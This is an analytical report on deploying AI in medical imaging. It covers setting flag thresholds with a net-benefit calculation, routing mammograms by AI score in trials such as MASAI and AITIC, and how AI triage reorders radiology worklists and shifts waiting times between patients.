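A service that reviews AI flags has to decide how many its readers can handle. The Hungarian service's pilots flagged about 11% of women, which was too many for routine use, so it moved to a stricter threshold that flagged 7.4%. Ng and colleagues also simulated an even stricter setting. Across the larger pilot and routine use, it would have cut the flags from 2,210 to 731 and the extra cancers found from 24 to 21. Finding the three cancers it would have missed meant reviewing 1,479 more flags, or 493 per cancer, compared with about 35 per cancer for the other 21.

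For this reason, a service should judge a lower threshold by what the additional flags bring and not by the average over all flags. One way to do this is to express every cost and benefit in the same unit, for instance the harm of one false recall:

Net benefit = (*V* × cancers found) − false recalls − (*W* × hours of work)

*V* is the number of false recalls the service would accept to find one more cancer, and *W* is the value of an hour of reader time, also measured in false recalls. The service calculates the net benefit at each operating point and picks the point with the highest net benefit among those it has enough reader hours to support.

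As an example, take a service three times the size of GEMINI, which screens about 33,000 women a year. Suppose that two people review each flag for an average of 32 seconds, as the midpoints above imply, and that each recall takes an hour. Let *V* be 12 and *W* be 0.25:

| Per year | Stricter (OP1) | Looser (OP2) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags reviewed | 2,688 | 4,035 | 1,347 |
| Women recalled | 135 | 165 | 30 |
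| Cancers found | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| False recalls | 105 | 132 | 27 |
| Hours (review and recalls) | 183 | 237 | 54 |
| Net benefit | 209 | 205 | −4 |

The stricter setting is slightly better. Finding each of the three additional cancers at the looser setting takes nine more false recalls and 18 more hours, a total of 13.5 units, which exceeds the 12 the service would accept. The looser setting averages only 5.8 units per cancer, so a service that looked at averages would have chosen it. If *V* were 15, the looser setting would be better, provided the service could find 237 hours. With a budget of 200 hours, it would have to use the stricter setting whatever the value of *V*.

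These inputs are uncertain. The difference between GEMINI's two operating points depends on a single cancer, and a few more or fewer cancers would reverse the choice. The Hungarian figures point the same way, at about ten false recalls per additional cancer, but they come from the same software. A service should replace these estimates with its own results after a few months.

The value of a find is also a matter of judgement that a trial can't settle. One guide is how much work and how many false recalls programmes already accept. Each extra cancer found by a Dutch second reader took 19 to 24 hours, counting an hour for each recall, and came with between six and seven false recalls. A programme that considers this worthwhile should probably accept similar numbers for each cancer found through AI, as long as the cancers are equally dangerous.

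*Artificial intelligence system for identification of overlooked lung metastasis* (2025) applies a simpler version of this method, called decision curve analysis, to abdominal CT scans of 878 cancer patients in Seoul. Thirteen had tumours at the base of the lungs that the radiologist had not reported. At its strictest threshold, the software flagged 59 patients and caught nine of the 13. At its loosest, it flagged 251 and caught 12. The study concludes that the software would do more good than harm if the harm of a false positive were no more than 1/26 of the benefit of finding a missed tumour.

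The authors think hospitals would easily meet this condition because a false positive mostly means a second look by a radiologist. That is reasonable where reviewers can dismiss false flags without involving the patient. Reviewers in Seoul dismissed about half of the flagged patients without missing any true findings, but many false positives remained, and some of those patients might have needed further scans. A calculation that weights all false positives equally doesn't account for the difference between an extra look at an image and an unnecessary scan.

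### Who should review

Sending the alert back to the original reader, as PRAIM did, is the fastest option because the images are still open and nobody else has to learn the case. But readers are judging their own decisions, and some may be much more willing than others to change their minds. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the AI's positive flags and others almost none. These radiologists saw the AI result while reading, not afterwards, and the researchers could not tell which of them were right more often. The variation still suggests that, if the original reader alone decides, a patient's result may depend on who was on duty.

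A colleague who reviews the flag has no earlier decision to defend, and the system can hide the first reader's name. But the colleague needs the patient's earlier images. Without them, the external chest X-ray reviewer forwarded findings that the hospital already knew about.

A panel costs two or three times as much per flag as a single radiologist but may be more accurate. In the larger Hungarian pilot, three radiologists read every flag and one of them made the final decision using all three opinions. They found 13 cancers in 1,024 flags, with nine false recalls. In routine use, a single radiologist reviewed each flag, and the service found 11 cancers in 1,186 flags, with 37 false recalls. The fourfold difference in false recalls is large enough to take seriously, although the comparison is not a fair test because the threshold had changed and the pilot's reviewers were recalling women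 who had already received a result.

A sensible compromise for screening is to have one experienced colleague review every flag, and add a second reviewer only when the first wants to recall the woman or is unsure. At GEMINI's pace, reviewing 1,345 flags this way would take little more than 12 hours of readers' time, compared with 24 to 36 hours for full panels. One person could permanently dismiss a correct flag, so a second reviewer should also re-read a random sample of the dismissals. Emergency alerts, such as one for possible bleeding in the brain, should go straight to whichever radiologist is on duty, with the formal review afterwards.

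## Using the AI score to decide how many people read a case

Extra reads and safety nets add human work to double reading. A programme can instead use the AI score to decide how many people read each mammogram. Under most such rules, low-scoring examinations get one reader or none, and high-scoring ones get two. Under some, the software alone decides the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring cases, and people read only the uncertain ones in between.

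### The MASAI trial

The best evidence comes from the MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites in 2021 and 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

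Radiologists in the AI group could see the score while reading. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were supposed to turn on the marks only after looking at the images. The software labelled the top 1% of examinations "extra high risk", and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read.

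| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The last three rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The abstract gives interval cancers as rates, 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, and the counts in the table are calculated from those rates.

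Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). These totals count a consensus meeting as about two readings. If a meeting takes as long as five readings, as Warren and colleagues assumed for arbitration, the reduction is still 42%, because the number of meetings hardly changed.

Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers than the control group, which is reassuring about overdiagnosis. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the slowest-growing kind.

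### What the interval cancers show

MASAI mainly tested whether using AI led to many more interval cancers, with a non-inferiority margin of a 20% rise. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI group passed narrowly, since the upper limit was just below the margin of 1.20.

Many reports presented this result as a reduction, including AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. A radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) also treated the 12% as an established benefit. A 12% fall is the trial's best single estimate, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography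 Screening* gives the absolute range as 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more per 1,000 women. The estimate rests on a difference of 11 cancers, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.41). By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% fall.

The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive "non-luminal A" types, 43 compared with 59. That is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report the difference only descriptively, and chance could explain this gap too.

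The rise in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031) but is harder to interpret. The measure counts interval cancers as misses, and finding a harmless lesion raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. If AI had found the same 76 extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, about two-thirds of the reported gain.

In all, the AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group 355. Randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers of tumours, so undiagnosed cancers in the control group probably account for much of the difference. The next screening round will help to show whether AI found the extra cancers earlier, in which case the AI group should then have fewer cancers than the control group. If it doesn't, overdiagnosis becomes a more likely explanation.

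### Routing or marks?

In MASAI, most women in the AI group had one fewer reader than women in the control group, and their radiologists also had AI scores and marks and an instruction about the top 1%. Because the trial made these changes together, it can't show how much each contributed to the results.

Routing reduced the number of readings, but it probably doesn't explain the 29% gain in cancer detection, because taking away a second reader is unlikely to find more cancers. That gain probably came from the information the software gave the radiologists. The gain was only 20% in the first 80,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI, although chance could also explain the difference.

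It is less clear whether routing missed some cancers but the marks helped readers find enough others to make up for them. If so, a programme that copied the routing but hid the marks would find fewer cancers than MASAI, and one that showed the marks but kept two readers for everyone would find more. A four-group trial could settle this by testing routing and double reading, each with and without marks. The best hint so far is the GEMINI simulation by de Vries and colleagues, which tested routing with the AI output hidden from readers. One routing rule missed none of the 106 cancers that double reading had found, and another missed one.

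Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that they wanted the scores to influence radiologists. They hoped a low score would make readers less likely to raise a false alarm and a high score would make them less likely to miss a cancer.

### Choosing two thresholds for 10,000 screens

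Lång and colleagues also published the number of women, recalls and cancers at each score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Scaled to 10,000 women, the results are:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | False recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 7,617 | 1.5 | 63 |
| 8–9 | 1,588 | 7.5 | 38 |
| 10 | 719 | 52 | 52 |
| No score | 76 | 0 | 1 |

A programme now has to set two thresholds. Nobody reads examinations that score at or below the lower threshold, two people read those above the upper threshold, and one person reads the rest. Two people also read the examinations of the 76 women without a score. Ordinary double reading would take 20,000 reads.

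| No reader | One reader | Two readers | Reads | Reads saved | Cancers left to one reader | Cancers left unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 1–7 | 8–10 | 12,383 | 38% | 1.5 | 0 |
| – | 1–9 | 10 | 10,795 | 46% | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 2–9 | 10 | 8,700 | 57% | 8.8 | 0.3 |
| 1–7 | – | 8–10 | 4,766 | 76% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1–7 | 8–9 | 10 | 3,178 | 84% | 7.5 | 1.5 |

Single readers in MASAI found all of these cancers, so the question is how many more a second reader would have found. In England, the second reader added about one cancer for every ten that the first reader found. At that rate, a second reader would find one extra cancer for every 155 or so examinations with a score of 10, every 2,200 with a score of 8 or 9, and every 52,000 with a score of 1 to 7. The average for English double reading was one per 1,284 examinations.

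Setting the upper threshold at 9, as MASAI did, therefore removes the second readings that find the fewest cancers. A programme with readers to spare could lower it to 7, which would add 1,588 reads and find perhaps one more cancer. On these figures, a second reading of the lowest-scoring cases is very hard to justify.

The calculation probably understates what a second reader would add, because low-scoring cancers may be fainter than average, so a first reader may miss more of them. It also leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the software gave 45% of interval cancers a score of 10. If 55% of interval cancers in MASAI also scored below 10, another eight or nine women in every 10,000 had a single reader and later developed an interval cancer. Some of those tumours would not have been visible to any reader.

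Thresholds also need local checking. Transpara's makers calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but in Sweden's MASAI trial 21% scored 1 and 7% scored 10. Scores of 1 to 7 covered 76% of women there and 64% in a Spanish trial that used the same version, so the same cutoff would save less work in Spain.

### Three routing rules

MASAI's rule uses only the AI score. Other rules also use the first reader's decision, or how accurate readers have been on similar cases.

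**The supporting reader.** *Artificial intelligence as supporting reader in breast screening* (2023) proposes that AI should count as the second reader only when it agrees with the first:

1. The first reader decides whether to recall the woman, and the AI does the same separately.
2. If they agree, their shared decision stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person reads the mammogram and the AI's opinion no longer counts.
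4. If the two people disagree, the case goes to arbitration.

The study simulated this on 280,594 past screens. The first reader and the AI disagreed on 35,199, or 13%. If the AI had been an ordinary second reader, all of these would have gone to arbitration. Under the supporting-reader rule, only 5,056 did (2% of all screens), because the second human reader usually agreed with the first. Total readings before arbitration fell by 44%.

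The drawback is that a cancer both people would pass is still missed when AI flags it, because the second reader overrules the flag. The rule maintains the standard of double reading but does little to raise it. De Vries and colleagues later simulated the rule in GEMINI and addressed this weakness by adding an extra read of AI flags. In both simulations, though, the second reader's decisions came from ordinary double reading. In practice, a second reader would see only disputed cases and would know it, which could change how they judge them.

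**Decision referral.** Christian Leibig and colleagues, some of them at the company Vara, published this rule in 2022. The software makes the decision when it is confident and refers the case to a radiologist when it isn't, according to Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads*:

1. If the score is below a lower threshold, the software reports the mammogram as normal.
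2. If the score is above an upper threshold, the software marks the woman for recall.
3. If the score is in between, a radiologist decides.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* gives the results on test data:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The radiologist and software together did better than the radiologist alone, even though the software alone did worse. This is possible because the software's errors cluster in the middle of its score range, and it refers those cases to the radiologist. But the comparison was with one radiologist, whereas German screening uses two and a consensus conference. Screening had also found all the cancers in the test data, so the results don't show how well the combination detects interval cancers.

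Automatic recall is the weakest part of the rule. In the first MASAI analysis, the software labelled 490 women extra high risk, and 136 of them had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have produced 354 false alarms. The radiologists recalled 189, of which 53 were false alarms. When Eisemann and colleagues used decision referral in live screening in PRAIM, the software tagged normal cases and issued safety-net alerts, but radiologists made every decision.

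**Learned deferral.** Decision referral measures only the software's confidence, but a case that is hard for software may be just as hard for people. CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues at Google described in 2023, also uses the past performance of clinicians:

1. Collect past cases with the AI score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.
2. For each range of scores, estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are wrong, giving missed disease more weight than false alarms.
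3. Send new cases to a clinician only in the ranges where clinicians do better.

The method doesn't need the images or any change to the original AI. In a retrospective test on British mammograms, it cut false positives by 25% compared with double reading, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' work by about two-thirds.

MASAI's counts show how such a rule would work. Suppose that finding a cancer is worth 12 false recalls, as in the earlier GEMINI example. For scores of 8 and 9, radiologists found 30 cancers (worth 360 false recalls) and made 151 false recalls, so a person should read these cases. For scores of 1 to 7, they found six cancers (worth 72) and made 253 false recalls, so under the rule only the software would read them. Some of those 253 recalls were for symptoms the women had reported, and would have happened whatever the AI score. Even if all 114 symptom recalls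 among single-read women belonged to this group, radiologists would still have made at least 23 false recalls per cancer, more than the 12 that the rule allows.

The rule's reliability depends on its record of past cases. Six cancers are too few to estimate how often readers miss low-scoring tumours, and readers may behave differently once they know the software sends them only difficult cases.

Dutch researchers later kept the idea of handing over uncertain cases but measured uncertainty directly. One of their measures was entropy, which for a probability of cancer *p* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Entropy is highest, at 1, when *p* is 50%, and falls to 0.08 when *p* is 1% or 99%. They set their thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. With the entropy measure, the software would have missed one cancer that screening had found, according to AuntMinnie's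 *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*.

### Cases that no person reads

The idea of leaving low-scoring mammograms unread goes back at least to *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019). In that study's data, leaving mammograms with scores of 1 to 5 unread would have reduced the workload by 47% but excluded 7% of the cancers. In MASAI, 60% of the women had scores in this range, and they accounted for 1.6% of the cancers found at screening. The software has probably improved, but the two sets of cases are also very different.

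The main argument for leaving these cases unread is that radiologists find so few cancers in them. In MASAI, they found one cancer in about 5,100 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. At the usual reading speeds, that is 47 to 68 hours of reading per cancer, compared with 11 to 16 hours for a Dutch second reader.

One objection is that MASAI's radiologists knew these women had low scores and may have looked less carefully. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, helps answer this objection. It applied two strategies to each of 31,301 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. In one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, the software reported examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

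The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading. It missed 24 cancers that standard reading had found. In 13 of these cases, radiologists had read the examination with AI support and cleared it. The other 11 cancers were in examinations with AI scores of 1 to 7, which nobody would have read under this strategy. Nine of the 11 were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast from many low-dose X-rays, and two were in women who had ordinary mammograms.

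The workload figures in Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* imply that about 10,800 ordinary mammograms and 9,100 tomosynthesis examinations would have gone unread. That works out to one missed cancer in about 5,400 mammograms and one in about 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations. The mammogram rate is very close to MASAI's, although these radiologists had not seen the AI scores. It is based on only two missed cancers, however, so the true rate could be three times as high.

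AI triage of tomosynthesis needs more caution. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) cites a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations, which reported that AI triage could cut reading by about 70% but would miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Removing the second reader from every examination would cut reading by only 50%, so a 70% cut means that many examinations would not be read by a radiologist at all.

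AITIC's recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% and failed the trial's non-inferiority test, although Allegretto's article says it passed. The extra recalls came from cases that people read, not from the unread ones. There were between six and seven extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, about the same as for a Dutch second reader, so failing the test is a weak reason on its own to reject the strategy.

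A stronger argument against leaving cases unread is that AITIC can't show how many interval cancers would result. Every woman in the trial also had standard double reading, so radiologists caught the 11 low-scoring cancers that the software would have passed. MASAI did follow women for interval cancers, but a radiologist read every mammogram, so it doesn't show what happens to women whose images nobody reads.

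Another way to defend leaving cases unread is to quote the negative predictive value, the share of examinations called normal that are free of cancer. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports values of about 99.8% to 99.9% for AI in an American study. These values are less reassuring than they sound because few women screened have cancer. At the Dutch prevalence, a program that called every mammogram normal would score 99.1%. A value of 99.8% means two cancers in every 1,000 unread examinations, ten times the rate that MASAI's radiologists found among low-scoring examinations.

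Radiologists also notice blurred images and consider the symptoms that women report, so a programme in which no radiologist read low-scoring cases would need another way to do both. A software error would matter more too. If an update made the software score one type of cancer too low, every affected woman would get a normal result, and the programme might not find out until interval cancers appeared.

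The rules are still more cautious than the trials. The European guideline suggests against replacing two readers with one reader and AI, as MASAI did for 92% of its AI group, so leaving cases unread departs even further from the guideline. Elhakim told RSNA that national guidelines prohibit fully replacing human radiologists. Vara's European certification of September 2026 allows its software to clear normal mammograms on its own, but a screening programme still has to decide whether to use it that way and who is responsible for a missed cancer. AITIC's investigators call for more research on the legal and safety questions.

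A programme that wants to try having AI alone read some mammograms could start with ordinary ones that score 1. In MASAI, these made up 21% of examinations and contained one of the 244 cancers found. Having people read a random sample could catch gross errors but would almost never find a cancer, so the programme would also have to track interval cancers in every woman whose mammogram no one read.

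## Ordering the reading queue by AI flags

AI can also influence when a radiologist reads a scan. If the software flags a possible urgent finding, such as bleeding in the brain, the scan moves towards the front of the worklist. A radiologist still reads every scan, and no faster than before, so moving one patient forward makes others wait longer. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and two colleagues, all at the FDA, count more than 87 such products that the agency has cleared.

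### The arithmetic of a two-class queue

Suppose one radiologist reads scans in order of arrival, except that flagged scans go ahead of unflagged ones. The radiologist always finishes the scan in hand before opening another. If scans arrive at random, the average waits are:

*W*₊ = *R* / (1 − *r*₁)

*W*₋ = *R* / ((1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*))

- *W*₊ and *W*₋ are the average times that flagged and unflagged scans wait before the radiologist opens them.
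- *r* is the share of the radiologist's time that reading takes up, or scans per minute multiplied by minutes per scan. If it reaches 1, the queue grows without limit.
- *r*₁ is the share of the radiologist's time that flagged scans take up.
- *R* is the average time a new scan waits for the radiologist to finish the one in hand, counting zero if the radiologist is free. It equals half the arrival rate multiplied by the average squared reading time.

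This is the one-device case of the general formulas that Mastrianni and colleagues use. Without AI, every scan waits *R* / (1 − *r*) on average.

Take a department that receives ten scans an hour and needs five minutes for each. Reading then fills 50 minutes of every hour, so *r* is 0.83. The FDA researchers assume that reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones. Under that assumption, a scan in progress has another five minutes to go on average, however long the radiologist has already spent on it. *R* is therefore 0.83 × 5, or 4.2 minutes. (If every scan took exactly five minutes, *R* and all the waits below would be half as long.)

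Now suppose that 10% of patients have the disease and that the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Out of 100 scans, it flags nine with disease and nine without. These 18 scans take up 15% of the radiologist's time, so *r*₁ is 0.15.

| Average wait, in minutes | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans | 25 | 4.9 |
| Unflagged scans | 25 | 29.4 |
| Patients with the disease | 25 | 7.4 |
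| All patients | 25 | 25 |

The third row uses a formula from *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023): sensitivity × *W*₊ + (1 − sensitivity) × *W*₋. Patients with the disease wait about 18 minutes less on average. But the one in ten whom the AI misses are in the unflagged group and wait over four minutes longer than they would have without it. The average across all patients stays at 25 minutes because reordering only shifts waiting time from some people to others.

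### Quiet departments and false flags

The gain depends on there being a queue to jump. With the same software and reading times, the results at different arrival rates are:

| Scans per hour | Ordinary wait | Average saving with disease | Extra wait if AI misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 min | 0.3 min | 0.1 min |
| 6 | 5.0 min | 2.0 min | 0.5 min |
| 10 | 25.0 min | 17.6 min | 4.4 min |
| 11 | 55.0 min | 43.5 min | 10.9 min |

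At three scans an hour, the software saves a patient with the disease about 20 seconds. Going from ten scans an hour to eleven more than doubles both the benefit and the harm. Adding a second radiologist reduces both, because it shortens the queue for everyone and leaves less waiting time for the software to save.

Patients with the disease can still save time on average when the software raises many false flags. If specificity drops from 90% to 50% at ten scans an hour, the software flags more than half of all scans, but these patients still save nearly 14 minutes on average. Those whose disease it misses fare much worse, as their wait rises from 29 minutes to 45. At a specificity of 10%, the software flags 90% of both healthy and sick patients, and the average saving falls to zero. A hospital that looks only at the average for patients with the disease could therefore overlook a serious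 delay for the few whose disease the software missed.

### Several devices in one queue

Hospitals increasingly run several of these products at once, and Mastrianni and colleagues modeled what happens when they share a worklist. In the model, a hospital can either put all flagged scans in one priority class, which the radiologist reads in order of arrival, or rank them by the urgency of the suspected condition. The model also compares radiologists who finish the current scan with those who interrupt it as soon as a higher-priority scan arrives.

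The main example is a queue of brain scans with three kinds of stroke. One device flags large vessel occlusion, a blockage in a main artery of the brain, and another flags subdural haemorrhage, bleeding beneath the brain's outer lining. No device flags subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding over the brain's surface, even though the model ranks it as more urgent than subdural haemorrhage.

The figures below use the model's inputs for one radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and spends an average of 30 minutes on each scan. Without AI, the average wait would be 120 minutes.

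| Change in average wait, in minutes | One class, finishing | Ranked, finishing | One class, interrupting | Ranked, interrupting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large vessel occlusion | −82 | −86 | −102 | −107 |
| Subdural haemorrhage | −83 | −82 | −104 | −102 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | +19 | +20 | +24 | +24 |

Ranking the flags makes little difference here. It saves patients with a blocked artery another four or five minutes and delays patients with subdural bleeding by a minute or two. Interrupting has a larger effect because each scan takes so long to read. In the earlier example, where readings took five minutes, interrupting would bring flagged scans forward by only about four minutes, which may not justify breaking a radiologist's concentration.

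Patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage wait longer under every arrangement than they would without AI. If the hospital used only the device for blocked arteries, they would wait about six minutes longer. Adding the second device raises the extra wait to about 20 minutes, because they now also wait behind patients flagged for a less urgent kind of bleeding. Ranking can't help them, since it only reorders flagged scans. A few move forward when the second device flags their scan by mistake, and if it raised enough false flags, patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage would on average wait less than without AI.

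These minutes are only illustrative. Waits in the model are proportional to reading time, so with five-minute readings the 20-minute delay would be about three minutes. The model's 21% prevalence of subdural haemorrhage comes from a study in which 21% of scans showed bleeding of any kind, so the model probably moves too many patients ahead in the queue. Its accuracy figures come from real devices that detect brain haemorrhage in general, so subarachnoid haemorrhage is better understood as a stand-in for any urgent condition that no device covers.

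Mastrianni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet checked the multi-device model against hospital data. But the delay for patients whose conditions no device covers doesn't depend on the model's finer details, because reordering the queue leaves the total waiting time unchanged. A trial that times only the patients a device is meant to help can't detect this delay.

### Measured turnaround times

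The FDA team has tested its simpler, one-device model on real records. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied 11,252 CT scans for blood clots in the lungs at a Chicago hospital, before and after it installed Aidoc's software. They measured the time from the end of the scan to the first report for patients who had a clot:

| | Before AI | After AI | Saving | Saving the model predicted |
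|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min | 29.6 min |
| Nights, weekends and holidays | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min | 2.1 min |

The saving during working hours was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6 to 39 minutes), but the saving at other times could easily be due to chance. The model's inputs imply that three radiologists would be busy about 95% of the time during working hours and 64% at other times, which explains why the gain nearly disappears at night.

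However, the match between prediction and measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. The prediction is based on three radiologists, but the department usually had three or four available. With four, the model predicts almost no saving in working hours, which would contradict the measured result. The team also had to exclude about a third of the original scans because staff had entered completion times later than the reports.

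This sensitivity to staffing may explain why other studies disagree. Thompson and colleagues list three studies of suspected lung clots, with average savings of 7, 8 and 12 minutes. Only the 12-minute saving was statistically significant. For clots found by chance on scans ordered for other reasons, one study reported that median turnaround fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148, while another found no significant change.

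Studies of brain haemorrhage suggest that AI flags most help patients whose scans have low priority. *Advanced machine learning in action* (2018) reports that AI cut the time to diagnosis of new haemorrhages in outpatients by 96%. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, examined 8,723 head CTs and found no significant difference in how soon radiologists opened flagged and unflagged emergency scans. Emergency scans are usually near the front of the queue already, whereas an outpatient scan may go unread for hours.

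*Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* reports that average turnaround at a trauma centre rose after the hospital introduced AI, from 67 to 80 minutes for scans with haemorrhage and from 91 to 133 minutes for scans without. Something besides the software had probably changed, since reordering alone can't slow down both groups. Among emergency patients, turnaround was about four minutes faster for scans with haemorrhage and about ten minutes slower for scans without. Reordering would be expected to produce this pattern, but each period had fewer than 60 emergency haemorrhages, too few to rule out chance.

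### Do haemorrhage alerts make radiologists more accurate?

An urgent flag might also stop a radiologist from missing a bleed. In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2024), Cody Savage and colleagues tested this on 9,954 head CTs at one hospital. Radiologists worked for seven weeks without the software's results and, a few months later, for nine weeks with pop-up alerts. A panel reviewed every disagreement between the AI and the reports, along with a sample of the other scans.

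| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Average turnaround, scans with haemorrhage | 147.1 min | 149.9 min |

Only the fall in specificity was statistically significant. Among 1,000 patients without a haemorrhage, radiologists wrongly reported a haemorrhage in about seven with the alerts and two without. Some radiologists may have accepted false flags, although the two periods also differed in their patients and, slightly, in the number of radiologists. The alerts were unlikely to improve sensitivity much, because these radiologists had missed only about ten of 735 haemorrhages without them. According to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*, the radiologists alone were also more accurate than the software alone. Alerts might be more useful to a tired generalist at night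 than to the neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists in this study.

The pop-ups may explain why turnaround didn't improve. O'Neill and colleagues had earlier tried three ways of delivering haemorrhage flags at a busy academic practice, in work that accompanies Bhalla and O'Connor's *Should Artificial Intelligence Tell Radiologists Which Study to Read Next?* (2021). Neither pop-ups on a side monitor nor marks in the worklist affected waiting times. When the practice used the flags to reorder the list, flagged scans waited 12.0 minutes and unflagged ones 15.5, after adjustment for how busy the queue was. Routine requests gained the most. The saving is small, but it suggests that hospitals have to reorder the list itself to get scans read sooner.

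### When a faster report doesn't help the patient

A faster report helps only if someone acts on it sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes the LungIMPACT trial, which tested this with 93,326 chest X-rays requested by family doctors in England. The trial randomised whole days to have AI prioritisation on or off. When it was on, X-rays with abnormal AI results moved up the worklist. The person writing the report could see the AI result in both groups.

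| Median time from X-ray | Without AI priority | With AI priority |
|---|---|---|
| To report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

Reports arrived 13 hours sooner, but patients didn't get their CT scans any sooner. The two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily be due to chance. The software had marked something abnormal on the X-rays of about 90% of the patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, so poor detection doesn't explain the result. More likely, the hospitals had no spare capacity to bring the next tests forward. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent suspicious cases for a CT the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

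Larger claimed benefits are credible only if reordering could plausibly have caused them. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study in which patients with brain haemorrhage spent 1.3 fewer days in hospital after AI triage began. Reordering usually saves only minutes in an emergency, so other changes at the hospital probably account for much of that reduction.

Other studies combine reordering with a tool that speeds up reporting. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then reported them again using an AI-sorted list and software that drafted the reports. Average turnaround, counted from the start of the reporting session, fell from 711 to 42 minutes for critical X-rays and from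 826 to 88 minutes for normal ones. Reordering alone would have made normal X-rays wait longer, but their turnaround fell because the typical report took about 30 seconds instead of two minutes, which shortened the wait for all X-rays.

### Safeguards

One way to protect patients whose disease the software misses is to set a maximum wait, after which any scan moves to the front. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, tested this by simulating about a million X-rays at a Hamburg hospital. The software looked for eight findings and ranked them by urgency, with pneumothorax first. For patients with a pneumothorax, turnaround was:

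| | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 min | 890 min |
| AI priority | 35.6 min | 1,178 min |
| AI priority with a maximum wait | 38.5 min | 979 min |

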